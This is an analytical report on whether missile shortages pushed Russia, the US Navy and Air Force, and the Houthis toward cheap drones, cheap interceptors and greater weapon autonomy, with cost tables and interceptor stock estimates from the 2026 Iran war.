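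CSIS also compared the monthly launches of each weapon. In 2024 ballistic missile launches tended to fall when drone launches rose, which suggests Russia was substituting one for the other. Cruise missile launches tended to rise with drone launches, which suggests the opposite. By October 2025 both correlations were almost zero. A year of monthly totals is too little data to prove much, but it gives no sign that drones were still replacing missiles.

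Russia is still short of some missiles. Shumlianskyi puts its Kalibr stock at more than 450, about twice Reznikov's figure for November 2022, but its Kh-101 stock at no more than 100. In the heaviest months Russia fires Iskanders faster than it makes them. These shortages may still create some demand for drones, but it would have to be a small part of the total.

### Price, air defences and factories

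Drones may be the cheaper way to deliver explosives even when missiles are plentiful. By Anokhin's figures, about 32,200 strike drones made 7,263 hits in 2025, or one hit for every 4.4 drones. CSIS says a Shahed carries about 50 kilograms of explosive, as little as a tenth of what a standard Russian missile carries. Delivering as much explosive as one missile that gets through would therefore take up to ten drone hits, or 44 strike drones.

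At $35,000 each, the middle of CSIS's price range, those drones cost about $1.5 million. Luftlage's *Networking the Shahed* cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of $70,000 for a current model, which raises the total to about $3.1 million. Meduza's figure of $7.5 billion for the first 1,300 missiles comes to $5.8 million per missile. If missiles cost half that and defenders stopped none of them, the $70,000 drone would lose its cost advantage. Ten small warheads also can't always destroy what one large one can. Still, Russia had a good reason to buy drones even without a missile shortage.

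Russia also uses drones to help its missiles get through. Anokhin finds that raids of more than 400 drones, which Russia has mounted four or five times in most months since mid-2025, are mainly part of combined attacks with missiles. Drones have their lowest hit rates in these raids. On the night of 26 December 2025 Russia launched 519 drones and scored 25 hits, while some raids of 100 to 200 drones had hit rates of 40 to 50 percent. Large raids also tend to reach deeper into Ukraine, past more defences, so tactics don't explain all of the difference. But a commander who wanted only to hit targets with drones would have little reason to keep launching such large raids. In these combined attacks, having more missiles gives Russia more reason to launch drones.

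Factory output may now be keeping Russia's drone launches high. According to Aris (2026), in *Russia updates its drones to hit moving targets using "mesh" radios*, Iran had delivered roughly 4,500 Shaheds by April 2024, while Russia built up its own production at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, under the name Geran. The Economist reported that Russia could make about 100 a day, according to Ukrinform's *Russia's stockpiling of weapons demonstrate its commitment to achieving war goals*. In December 2025 Russia launched 3,065 strike drones, or about 99 a day. CSIS concludes that output now shapes the raids more than battlefield planning does.

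Ukraine's munitions shortage may have affected Russia's choice of weapons in 2026 more than any other shortage. Shumlianskyi writes that Russia turned to ballistic missiles, which Ukraine has too few Patriots to stop, after Ukraine shot down many of the cruise missiles Russia fired in February. Ballistic types made up 43 percent of the missiles Russia fired up to late August. A defender's shortage can therefore push the attacker towards more expensive weapons.

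### FPV drones in an army with more shells

Russia's use of small drones is a second test of whether shortages speed adoption, because its army adopted FPVs despite having a larger shell supply than Ukraine. It has since done much more than copy Ukraine's drones. Molloy describes the Molniya, a fixed-wing drone that carries a smaller FPV towards the front and releases it. Koretskyi said in November 2026 that Russia was using "tens of thousands" of fibre-optic FPVs.

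Russia had plenty of other weapons, including glide bombs, which are ordinary bombs with wings and guidance. ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes Russian forces using glide bombs, fibre-optic drones and Gerans together against Ukrainian supply routes. Unlike a crew firing ordinary shells, an FPV pilot can follow a truck down a road, so an army may want FPVs even if it has plenty of shells.

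An army can therefore adopt FPVs without a shell shortage, although Russia partly copied Ukraine. CSIS says Russia imitated Ukraine's mid-range drone strikes before it moved to cheap, mass-produced Molniyas. If a shortage sped up Ukraine's adoption, it may have indirectly sped up Russia's too.

### Who steers a Shahed

Since 2022 Russia has added several kinds of equipment to its Shaheds, and they change the human role in different ways.

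| Equipment | Reported since | Who picks the target | Who steers the last stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and inertial navigation | 2022 | A person, before launch | Autopilot |
| SIM card and mobile network antennas | Late 2023 | A person, before launch | Autopilot |
| Camera and mesh radio | Mid-2025 | An operator, during the flight | Operator |
| Infrared camera and Nvidia computer (MS series) | June 2025 | Unclear | Operator or software |
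| "Seeker" with a camera and small computer | 2026 | An operator, from about a kilometre away | Software |

The SIM cards probably help a drone find and report its position when jammers block satellite signals. Luftlage finds no evidence that operators can use them for sustained steering.

Mesh radios made a bigger difference. Each drone relays signals to the others, so an operator can reach one far beyond the horizon, see through its camera and steer it. In December 2025 a Geran reportedly hit a moving train about 80 kilometres from Belarus. These drones are less autonomous than the originals, because a person now controls the attack until impact. They also need trained operators, which Anokhin suggests may be one reason launches stopped growing in 2025.

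Operators can lose these links. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung reports that in early 2026 SpaceX promised to restrict the Russian army's use of Starlink, the satellite network Russia had used to extend its drones' range. CSIS reports that Russia was shifting some control to ground relays that use Belarusian infrastructure. Terminal guidance is another way to deal with a lost link. Aris reports that with the Seeker, an operator locks on to a target such as a locomotive and the drone then guides itself in, so the weapon is still semi-autonomous.

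The MS series is harder to classify. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia computer built for AI and video processing in one that Ukraine shot down in Sumy Oblast. Ukrinform's *New deadly Shaheds now fitted with camera, AI* says that the computer compares camera images with stored models "for additional guidance or automatic target selection". Under the Pentagon's definition, additional guidance would leave the drone semi-autonomous, while automatic selection could make it autonomous. The drone also had a radio modem, so an operator may have been able to steer it.

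Russian software has sometimes performed badly. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Newer drones, however, carry better computers.

Some of the newest equipment lets drones navigate with less outside help, but a person can still pick the place they attack. NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026) reports that these jet-powered drones can compare the ground below with stored terrain, so they can fly without satellite signals. A Ukrainian presidential adviser warned that Ukraine might have to turn off road lights if such drones attack in large numbers at night, according to Stanovych (2026) in *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*.

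Russia added most of this equipment to resist jamming or to hit moving targets, and it would have wanted to do both even if its missile depots were full. The number of drones may be a stronger reason to delegate targeting to software. A Geran flying at 185 km/h takes about 45 minutes to cover 140 kilometres, so having people steer all 300 strike drones in a large raid would require many trained operators at the same time. Software that finds targets would remove that limit.

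## The US Navy's missile use in the Red Sea

The US Navy fired more than 200 air defence missiles in its first 15 months of fighting Yemen's Houthis, using some of them, at $2 million or more apiece, to shoot down cheap drones. The Navy and the Air Force have since armed some destroyers and fighters with cheaper weapons. But officials mostly explain those purchases by cost, and the campaign seems to have done very little to shift the choice of targets to machines. Unlike Russia, which had a stock of missiles to run down before it bought Shaheds, the Houthis took up cheap drones without such a stock.

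### The campaign

On 19 October 2023 the destroyer USS Carney shot down weapons that the Houthis had launched towards Israel. A month later the Houthis began attacking commercial ships, and traffic through the Red Sea soon fell to less than half its normal volume (Johnsen, *CTC Sentinel*, 2025). The Navy only defended ships until January 2024, when the United States also began bombing launchers and radars in Yemen. Bilmes (2025), in *Costs of United States Military Activities in the Wider Middle East*, cites a count of more than 520 Houthi attacks on at least 176 ships over 18 months.

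Donald Trump ordered a much heavier campaign, Operation Rough Rider, in March 2025. US forces made more than 1,100 strikes in 52 days, then stopped after a truce that protected only American ships. The Houthis sank two Greek-owned vessels in July 2025. *Houthis Threaten Saudi Red Sea Ports As Coalition Mounts 'Military Response'* (Abouhassira and Tolba, 2026) reports that they have been fighting Saudi Arabia again since July 2026 and that on 29 November they threatened to strike Jeddah and other Saudi ports.

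### What the ships fired

Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, gave an official count of the missiles fired in January 2025. The numbers below come from TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*, and the prices come from *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025).

| Weapon | Fired in 15 months | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
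| SM-2, the standard missile against aircraft and cruise missiles | 120 | About $2 million | $240 million |
| SM-6, which can also stop ballistic missiles | 80 | About $4 million | $320 million |
| Evolved Sea Sparrow and SM-3, combined | 20 | $9 million to $28 million for an SM-3 | Depends on the mix |
| Five-inch gun shells | 160 | No figure | No figure |

The same *Military.com* article says that the ships fired these weapons in 380 engagements. That figure is more likely a count of rounds, since it is the sum of 220 missiles and 160 shells, and McLane said that crews used about two rounds for each incoming missile.

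Later totals for the whole campaign are less reliable. Responsible Statecraft estimated that the Navy had fired 168 SM-2s and 112 SM-6s by mid-2025. Both numbers are exactly 1.4 times McLane's, which matches extending 15 months of firing to 21 at the same rate. The Houthis attacked few ships in early 2025, so the true numbers could be lower, although Operation Rough Rider brought new attacks on the Navy.

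Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles* reports that the Navy fired more of these missiles during the campaign than in the previous 30 years. That difference mostly reflects how rarely anyone had shot at American ships since 1991, so supply is a better comparison. The Navy ordered about 125 SM-6s a year in the years before the campaign and fired them at a rate of 64 a year during it, so new missiles were arriving faster than crews used them. But the new missiles were supposed to enlarge the stock, and about half of them instead replaced those fired in the campaign.

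McLane did not say how many of the missiles hit drones. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the Navy was using a lot of interceptors on one-way attack drones. In the one fight that McLane described in detail, the destroyer USS Spruance shot down three ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and seven drones. If that fight was typical, drones were about half of what the Navy shot down, and the popular picture of it wasting its best missiles on drones is only partly right.

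### Why fire a $2 million missile at a drone?

Crews have very little time to shoot down a missile. A ship's radar cannot detect anything beyond the horizon, so a cruise missile skimming the waves first appears roughly 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, it reaches the ship in about 83 seconds. In January 2024, a cruise missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it (Ziezulewicz 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*). A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in about six seconds.

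A drone as slow as a Shahed takes eight minutes to cover 25 kilometres, so short reaction time explains the Navy's use of missiles against incoming missiles much better than its use of them against drones. Crews were often unsure what a drone was targeting. In December 2023 USS Mason shot down a drone that was heading towards it, and officials said afterwards that they were not sure the ship had been the target (Correll, 2023, *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time*). Drones also arrived alongside missiles, and crews then could not spend eight minutes on each one.

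The value of the ship matters more. A new destroyer costs over $2 billion and carries about 300 people. Firing two SM-2s costs $4 million, which is worth the money if it lowers the chance of losing the ship by 0.2 percentage points, even without counting the lives. McLane said that captains were not worried about the price of a missile, "nor should they be". Waiting until a drone is within gun range saves money but leaves less time for a second try. Naval News' *Mystery U.S. Navy Launcher Identified as Upgraded Coyote Missile Launcher* (2026) mentions a drone that missed a destroyer by 100 yards.

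In late 2023 the destroyers also had no cheap missile made for the job. They did have guns and jammers, and by January 2025 McLane said crews were using both, along with aircraft, against what he called more modest threats.

### Why ships run out before depots do

A destroyer keeps most of its missiles in 90 or 96 vertical cells set into the deck, each holding a sealed canister. The canisters are several metres long and can weigh more than a tonne, and a crane has to lower each one upright into an opening barely wider than the canister. In a swell, the crane and the ship move separately, so a canister containing propellant and explosive could swing into the deck or jam partway into the cell. Crews therefore reload in port or in sheltered water, which can take a ship out of combat for days. In October 2024 the Navy tested a device for reloading at sea on the cruiser USS Chosin, but only with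 an empty canister.

The result is a shortage that making more missiles can't fix. If Spruance had used two missiles on each of its 13 targets, it would have emptied up to 26 cells, more than a quarter of the ship's total, or fewer if some were Sea Sparrows, which fit four to a cell. Some of the other cells hold Tomahawks rather than interceptors. A small launcher bolted to the deck adds shots without taking up a cell, and sailors can refill it more easily, so cheap interceptors are attractive to a captain even when the depots on land are full.

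### What the 2025 strikes used up

Rough Rider used about 2,000 bombs and missiles worth more than $775 million, according to two officials cited in NBC News' *Trump operation against Houthis cost more than $1 billion*. A Defense Department official later said the figure was closer to $400 million, which other officials disputed. Johnsen cites estimates above $1 billion. Bilmes puts the whole cost of fighting the Houthis in the 2025 fiscal year at $2.8 billion to $4.9 billion, mostly for running aircraft carriers. Her upper figure looks about $1.1 billion too high, because it counts a second carrier for 182 days when her notes place it there for 60.

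Standoff weapons were a small part of the operation's cost. Officials cited by NBC listed at least 75 Tomahawks at $1.9 million each and at least 20 air-launched AGM-158 missiles at $1.5 million each, for a total of about $170 million. Most of the other munitions were bombs, and a 2,000-pound bomb costs about $85,000. Bombs have long been the American military's cheap way to strike, but aircraft have to carry them within reach of air defences, and the Houthis shot down at least seven Reaper drones during the operation.

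The Tomahawks were the hardest to replace. RTX, which makes them, built 100 in 2025 (Military Times, 2026). The carrier Eisenhower's strike group had already fired 135 on its earlier deployment (*Fleet at Risk as Navy Struggles to Refill Missile Stores*, 2025). Together with the 75 fired in Rough Rider, that is more than two years of production at the 2025 rate. Replacements also cost more. CSIS's *The 850 Tomahawks Launched in Operation Epic Fury* uses a price of $3.6 million from Navy budget documents.

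The White House had planned for a campaign of eight to ten months, which would have used 350 to 430 Tomahawks at the pace of the first 52 days. The campaign ended in less than two months, and the drain on weapons stocks was one of many reasons, according to a New York Times account summarised in The Maritime Executive's *Fight With Houthis Left a Dent in U.S. Navy's Weapons Inventory* (2025). The US could respond to a munitions shortage by stopping its campaign, an option Ukraine never had.

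A week after the truce, Admiral James Kilby, the Navy's top officer, told a House committee that the country needed to make more Tomahawks, anti-ship missiles and torpedoes. He also wanted to try other suppliers, whose missiles might not match the usual specifications but would be "more effective than no missile". This is the campaign's clearest case of an official asking for a substitute because the standard weapons were scarce. However, he was talking about long-range strike weapons, while the cheap weapons that the Navy and Air Force fielded in these years were for shooting down drones.

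### Rockets, Coyotes and guns

The Air Force changed weapons before the Navy did. Its fighters had been shooting down Houthi drones with air-to-air missiles, and in 2024 F-16s began using APKWS, a 70mm laser-guided rocket that was originally a weapon for hitting ground targets. The Air Force had announced a successful air-to-air test in 2019, about four years before the campaign began, according to TWZ's *F-16s Have Been Using Laser-Guided Rockets To Shoot Down Houthi Drones*. A standard pod holds seven rockets, which gives a pilot many more shots per flight. TWZ's *Laser Guided Rockets Now Primary Anti Drone Weapon For USAF Jets* describes the rocket as the main anti-drone weapon of Air Force jets in the Middle East.

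The rocket's cost-effectiveness depends on the price of a Houthi drone, and estimates differ. Bilmes gives a figure as low as $2,000, and Johnsen gives $10,000 to $20,000 for an attack. DefenseScoop reports that General Michael Kurilla, who led US forces in the region, told Congress $50,000 to $100,000. The table gives the cost-exchange ratios, assuming one shot per drone. The prices of the two air-to-air missiles come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Fighters Use New Laser-Guided Rockets to Shoot Down Houthi Drones*.

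| Weapon | Price per shot | Against a $20,000 drone | Against a $100,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM-6 | $4 million | 200 to 1 | 40 to 1 |
| SM-2 | $2 million | 100 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | $1 million | 50 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| AIM-9X air-to-air missile | $500,000 | 25 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Coyote interceptor | $125,000 | 6 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| APKWS rocket | $25,000 | 1.3 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |

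Only the rocket comes close to breaking even against a $20,000 drone. Against a $100,000 drone, the Coyote also comes close, and the rocket costs a quarter as much as the drone. The table leaves out the cost of flying the jet.

The Navy took longer. In March 2025 it announced that destroyers escorting the carrier Gerald R. Ford would carry two small interceptors, Raytheon's Coyote and Anduril's Roadrunner. A photograph from July 2025 shows Coyote launchers aboard USS Bainbridge, according to TWZ's *Coyote Loitering Drone Interceptors Have Arrived On US Navy Destroyers*. By April 2026 four more destroyers had launchers that held eight Coyotes instead of four. TWZ's *Navy Rushing To Arm Carrier Strike Groups With Hellfire Missiles* names six destroyers with Coyotes. If each had one launcher, the six ships had 40 interceptors ready to fire.

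The Navy also spent 2024 and 2025 money on launchers for radar-guided Hellfire missiles for two carrier groups, and in October 2025 it test-fired an anti-drone laser from a carrier's deck. *Navy Destroyer Packs New 'Piggy-Backed' Point Defense System* (Trevithick, September 2026) describes a new mount on a destroyer that combines a 30mm cannon with a heavy machine gun. None of these weapons replaces the SM-2 or SM-6 against targets faster than a drone.

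### Was the shortage the reason?

In March 2024 the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, Bill LaPlante, said that American stocks were "not depleted". He was speaking partly to deter adversaries, but he may have been right about the supply for current operations and wrong about the supply for a future war. *Soaring US munitions demand strains support for Israel, Ukraine, Taiwan* (Robertson, 2024) explains that the Pentagon works out its needs from war plans. Intelligence officers list the targets in a possible war, the services match weapons to them, and a classified formula turns the result into a number to buy. An SM-6 fired at a Houthi missile therefore leaves a gap in the plan for China even if the Red Sea ships have plenty. Kilby's argument to Congress was about this gap.

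The gap was real and resulted from firing missiles, so it counts as a shortage, but it only partly explains the cheap interceptors. RallyPoint's *Roadrunner and Coyote* quotes the officers who introduced the two interceptors as saying that they wanted to "get after the cost curve" and give captains more options. Kurilla talked about price. An Air Force official quoted by TWZ also cited the number of rockets a jet can carry, which is a kind of shortage, but aboard the aircraft rather than in the depots. All of these reasons would apply even if the depots were full.

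The order in which the services adopted cheap interceptors also gives the shortage explanation little support. Navy leaders were worried about their missile supply, yet the Air Force used a cheap substitute in combat a year before the Navy did. The Air Force had an easier job because its F-16s already carried the rocket, while adding a new launcher to a warship takes more work. The Navy also kept adding cheap interceptors after May 2025, by which time the Houthis had stopped shooting at its ships. It may have done so because the shortage had lasting effects or because it expected more drones. From February 2026, the Iran war brought more drones and further depleted stocks, so later purchases are weak evidence about the effect of the Red Sea shortage.

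The Navy mostly planned to restore its depleted stocks by buying more of the same missiles. Its 2026 budget plan included $7.9 billion for weapons, with the stated aim of replacing expended munitions and enlarging production lines, according to Fabey's *Pentagon Budget 2026*. I would guess that the shortage helped the cheap interceptors get money sooner, but that the cost of using SM-2s on drones would have brought these interceptors onto destroyers within a few years anyway.

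### Automatic fire came first

The Navy had weapons that could fire automatically decades before the Houthis had drones. Phalanx, the gun that saved Gravely, entered service in 1980 and combines a radar with a 20mm cannon that fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. According to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British Parliament, in automatic mode it detects, tracks and engages missiles without immediate human supervision, and it can reportedly follow six at once. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Navy's Aegis combat system alongside Phalanx as able to select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. Both are supervised autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition.

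The Navy automated guns such as Phalanx because sailors react too slowly. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains Navy ships, describes such guns as made for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". Six seconds is too short for a sailor to notice a missile, judge it and press a button. That reason for automation does not depend on a missile shortage, and Phalanx shells are cheap.

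The new weapons mostly leave people with more to do. An AMRAAM missile uses its own radar to steer through the last part of its flight, but somebody has to keep a laser on the drone until an APKWS rocket hits it. Coyote and Roadrunner can circle before they attack, so a crew can launch one at an unidentified object and keep looking while it flies. That extra time could prevent mistakes such as the one on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 during a long Houthi attack.

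The campaign probably changed the software of existing defences more than it changed who controls them. Analysts took about 40 days to go through a ship's data after the first engagement, but 48 hours by January 2025. Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* reports that the fleet had by then used the process 55 times to update tactics and programs.

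The nearest thing to a push for new autonomy came much later, in October 2026, when the Pentagon asked companies for drone boats, ready within 120 days, that can shoot down drones and helicopters with Hellfires, Stingers or APKWS rockets. It cited the cost-exchange ratio as its reason and said humans would supervise firing (Johnston (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 120-Day “Sprint” to Field Counter-UAS Armed USVs*). It also wants the boats to work where the enemy jams communications. Nobody can supervise a boat that has lost its link, so firing will stay under human supervision only if the Navy makes such boats hold their fire rather than decide alone. The Pentagon's wider interest in cheap autonomous weapons predates the campaign. It announced Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of them, in August 2023.

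### The Houthis had no stock to run down

The Houthis used drones against Saudi airports and oil installations years before they attacked ships, according to The Cipher Brief's *Cheap Drones, Expensive Consequences*. Bilmes writes that they assembled the cheapest ones in Yemen from low-cost Iranian parts. They had no large missile arsenal whose loss could have pushed them to use drones.

Iranian parts and training explain when the Houthis took up drones better than a missile shortage does. A poor armed group may always have too few missiles for its plans, which counts as a shortage under the usual definition, but a permanent shortage can't explain the timing. Johnsen says the Houthis depend heavily on Iran for ballistic missile components, targeting data and even officers to help carry out attacks on shipping.

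The Houthis used drones alongside missiles, not in place of them. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded a strike group in the Red Sea, told Janes' *In Red Sea, US Navy battles missiles, unmanned threats, and misinformation campaign* that the Houthis were sending ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, attack drones and, more recently, drone boats. Each kind of weapon makes the others harder to stop, as in Russia's raids on Ukraine.

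If a drone takes an hour to reach a ship sailing at 15 knots, the ship will have moved 28 kilometres since launch, so either a person has to correct the drone's course or the drone has to find the ship itself. Johnsen's account of Iranian targeting data and officers suggests that people did most of the guiding. The Houthis adopted cheap weapons as thoroughly as anyone, but there is little sign that they let software choose targets.

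## Missile stocks and cheap attack drones in the 2026 Iran war

The United States used up missiles far faster in the Iran war than in the Red Sea campaign, and it fired LUCAS, its cheap copy of the Shahed, in combat for the first time. But LUCAS was already in the Middle East when the war began, and US forces launched it on the first day, before the fighting had drained any stocks. The war may have led the Pentagon to buy more cheap drones, but the Pentagon already wanted them before it began.

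### The course of the war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Americans call the operation Epic Fury. Iran answered with ballistic missiles and drones against Israel, US bases and the Gulf states. A ceasefire on 8 April ended 39 days of heavy fighting, and most estimates of what American forces fired cover only those days.

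The two governments signed a preliminary agreement in June, but the United States struck Iran again on 8 July after attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026). Iran reportedly rejected another ceasefire proposal on 23 July, according to ISW's *Iran Update Special Report, July 24, 2026* (2026), and both sides paused their strikes late that month. By 7 December the talks had stalled. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that the two countries still exchange strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, while the US Navy blockades Iranian ports.

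### How far the stocks fell

The Pentagon keeps its inventories secret, so every public figure is an estimate. Most of these estimates draw on the work of Mark Cancian and Chris Park of CSIS, who use Pentagon budget documents, past purchases and reported battlefield use, according to Fox News' *US drains critical missile stockpiles*. CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, published during the April ceasefire, covers seven munitions and concludes that the United States may have used more than half its stock of four of them.

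The table tracks the three best-documented weapons. THAAD interceptors, like Patriots, stop ballistic missiles. The April stock figures come from Newsroom America's *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026), the late July figures from Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026), and the August figures from the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). Ruhe and Cicurel's *Arsenal of Procrastination* (2026) uses figures from press reports to argue for more missile production. J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026) summarises the November CSIS update.

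| Estimate | Patriot | THAAD | Tomahawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, April (39 days) | 1,060 to 1,430 fired of 2,330 | 190 to 290 fired of about 360 | More than 850 fired |
| Ruhe and Cicurel, July (39 days) | 1,200 fired, 1,100 left | 200 fired, 184 left | 850 fired, 2,250 left |
| CSIS, late July | About 65% used, fewer than 1,000 left | About 38% used, 234 to 278 left | No figure |
| CFR, August | More than 1,500 fired, fewer than 830 left | About 40% of 452 fired, fewer than 280 left | About 3,000 before, 2,000 left |
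| CSIS, November | About two-thirds used | About half used | About a third used |

The Patriot figures agree closely, partly because they share a source. The 1,500 missiles fired and the 830 left in August add up to 2,330, the starting stock CSIS estimated in April.

CSIS's April range implied that 70 to 170 THAAD interceptors remained, but its late July estimate, after more fighting, was 234 to 278. New deliveries can't explain the increase, since Ruhe and Cicurel report that the United States has received no interceptors since 2023. The difference probably comes from the opening stock, which is about 360 in the April figures and 452 in CFR's. If crews fired 190, they used 53 percent of the lower stock or 42 percent of the higher one, so people may agree on the number fired but disagree about whether half the THAADs are gone.

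Estimates also vary for the missiles that aircraft and army launchers fire. The JASSM-ER is the long-range version of the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile. Ruhe and Cicurel estimate that forces used 1,100 JASSM-ERs, or 42 percent of the stock, while CSIS estimated in November that forces had used about a third of all JASSMs. The stock of the army's new Precision Strike Missile was down by about 45 percent according to the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, but nearly exhausted according to CFR. That stock was small to begin with, and CSIS expects recent orders to refill it quickly.

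Even by the lowest estimates, crews fired Patriot interceptors about 16 times as fast as industry replaced them. They fired at least 1,060 in 39 days, while the factory, which produces 600 a year, made about 64. If Iran attacked again as heavily as it did in the spring, the 830 interceptors left in August would last about four weeks.

The United States still has plenty of other munitions. CFR reports that the war has not depleted the stocks of mortar rounds, artillery shells and unguided bombs, and in CFR's *Washington's Missile Shortage, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz adds that there are thousands of guided bomb kits. But these weapons have short ranges. Fletcher (2026), in *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows*, explains that forces may have to use munitions that reach less than 300 miles. Aircraft have to fly closer to the target to use them, which is far more dangerous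 against China than against a country whose air defences are already damaged.

### The dispute over whether there is a shortage

The Trump administration has variously denied that there is a shortage, blamed it on President Biden's gifts to Ukraine, and promised that manufacturers will soon speed up production. According to a CNN report carried by KQ2, Donald Trump told reporters that stocks were "in very good shape" but that he wanted to replenish "the more sophisticated stuff". Pete Hegseth has also played down the problem, though he has said restocking will take months for some weapons and years for others.

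The government's actions are better evidence of a shortage than its statements. CFR reports that the Pentagon moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, and Ruhe and Cicurel estimate that this left about 425 JASSM-ER cruise missiles for the rest of the world. In June the White House asked Congress for $21 billion to replace the munitions US forces had fired. In July General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, brought up the dwindling stocks at a meeting where Trump was weighing a major escalation, and Trump paused the strikes afterwards.

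Caine and others warned Trump of other drawbacks too, so concern about munitions may not have decided the matter. An article from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, challenges the idea that munitions alone are driving Iran policy (summarised in Small Wars Journal, 2026). Some of those warning of shortages also have something to gain. TRT World's *US running low on military stockpiles* quotes experts who see a mix of real shortfalls and self-interest in the warnings from arms companies and think tanks, and Caine himself was asking senators for money.

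Experts disagree less about US missile stocks than headlines suggest. In April, CSIS concluded that the United States had enough missiles for any plausible fight with Iran. It still thought so in November, but expressed "great concern" about a war with China. An official told The Washington Post in July that there were too few munitions to sustain a wider war with Iran safely. A four-week supply of Patriots seems closer to the official's view, but Iran may not be able to repeat the spring's attacks. Chris Park of CSIS notes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that Iranian launches were less frequent after fighting resumed than before the ceasefire.

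Crews have fired interceptors faster than factories replace them, but whether stocks are too small depends on what the United States plans for. Ruhe and Cicurel think it should hold 3.5 times what it fired in the 39 days of fighting, enough for a war with China that uses twice as much, a second war like the one with Iran, and a reserve. Their figures for what forces fired and what remained add up to the prewar stock, which can be compared with that target.

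| Missile | Before the war | Needed | Left in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 2,300 | 4,200 | 1,100 |
| THAAD | 384 | 700 | 184 |
| JASSM-ER | 2,600 | 3,850 | 1,500 |
| Tomahawk | 3,100 | 2,975 | 2,250 |

By this standard, the United States was already short of three of the four missiles before the war, and only the Tomahawk shortage came entirely from wartime firing. The standard is crude, though, because it assumes that a war with China would use 2,200 JASSM-ERs in six weeks, while a 2024 war game that Ruhe and Cicurel also cite used 500 in three weeks. At that pace the requirement would be about 2,650, almost exactly the prewar stock. Whether the United States was short of JASSM-ERs in February therefore depends on a forecast of wartime use that nobody can check.

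### LUCAS before the war

On 3 December 2025 US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced a task force called Scorpion Strike that had already formed a squadron of Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS) drones in the region. This was four months after Hegseth ordered the services to field affordable drones faster, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025). CENTCOM's *U.S. Navy in Middle East Employs Attack Drone at Sea* (2025) reports that the USS Santa Barbara launched a LUCAS from its flight deck in the Gulf two weeks after the announcement.

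The LUCAS drone's price is usually given as $35,000 or $55,000. CSIS uses the higher figure. DefenseScoop reports a range of $10,000 to $55,000 for the LUCAS "family of systems", so the two figures may describe different versions of the drone. The $35,000 figure is easy to confuse with the price of the original, the Shahed, because it is also the midpoint of the $20,000 to $50,000 range that Horowitz and Kahn give.

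The range of LUCAS, a copy of the Shahed, is uncertain. CSIS gives 500 miles (about 800 kilometres), while DefenseScoop calls it only "extensive". If 500 miles is right, LUCAS flies less than half as far as the Shahed, and reports that treat it as an American Shahed can make its range seem much longer than it is.

### What it attacked and who chose the targets

On 28 February the task force launched LUCAS drones from the ground, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat*. Army Recognition's *U.S. Conducts First Combat Use of LUCAS Kamikaze Drone* cites open reporting that they mostly attacked fixed targets, including Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps command posts, air defences, and missile and drone launch sites. CENTCOM did not disclose how many it fired, so LUCAS could account for anywhere from a few dozen to a few thousand of the more than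 13,000 targets US forces struck in the 39 days.

A fixed target has coordinates, so a person could choose it before launch. Defence Industry Europe's *Historic first* describes LUCAS as one of a family of fairly simple drones that fly a pre-programmed path. If a person chooses the target in advance, LUCAS is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, like a Shahed sent to a power station. DefenseScoop lists autonomy and swarming among LUCAS's capabilities, but companies and spokesmen can call a drone autonomous because it navigates without a pilot. Nothing public indicates that any LUCAS picked its own target in Iran.

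Replacing a Tomahawk with LUCAS therefore doesn't change who decides what to strike. It could if the Pentagon used swarms of LUCAS against mobile launchers, which may move while the drones are in flight. At a Shahed's cruising speed of 185 km/h, a drone would take more than four hours to fly 800 kilometres.

### Did LUCAS flip the cost curve?

In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that LUCAS drones had "flipped the cost curve" against Iran. According to CSIS, his reasoning was that the drones made Iran use its higher-end weapons. This is plausible, since Iran's drones had been making American air defences do the same.

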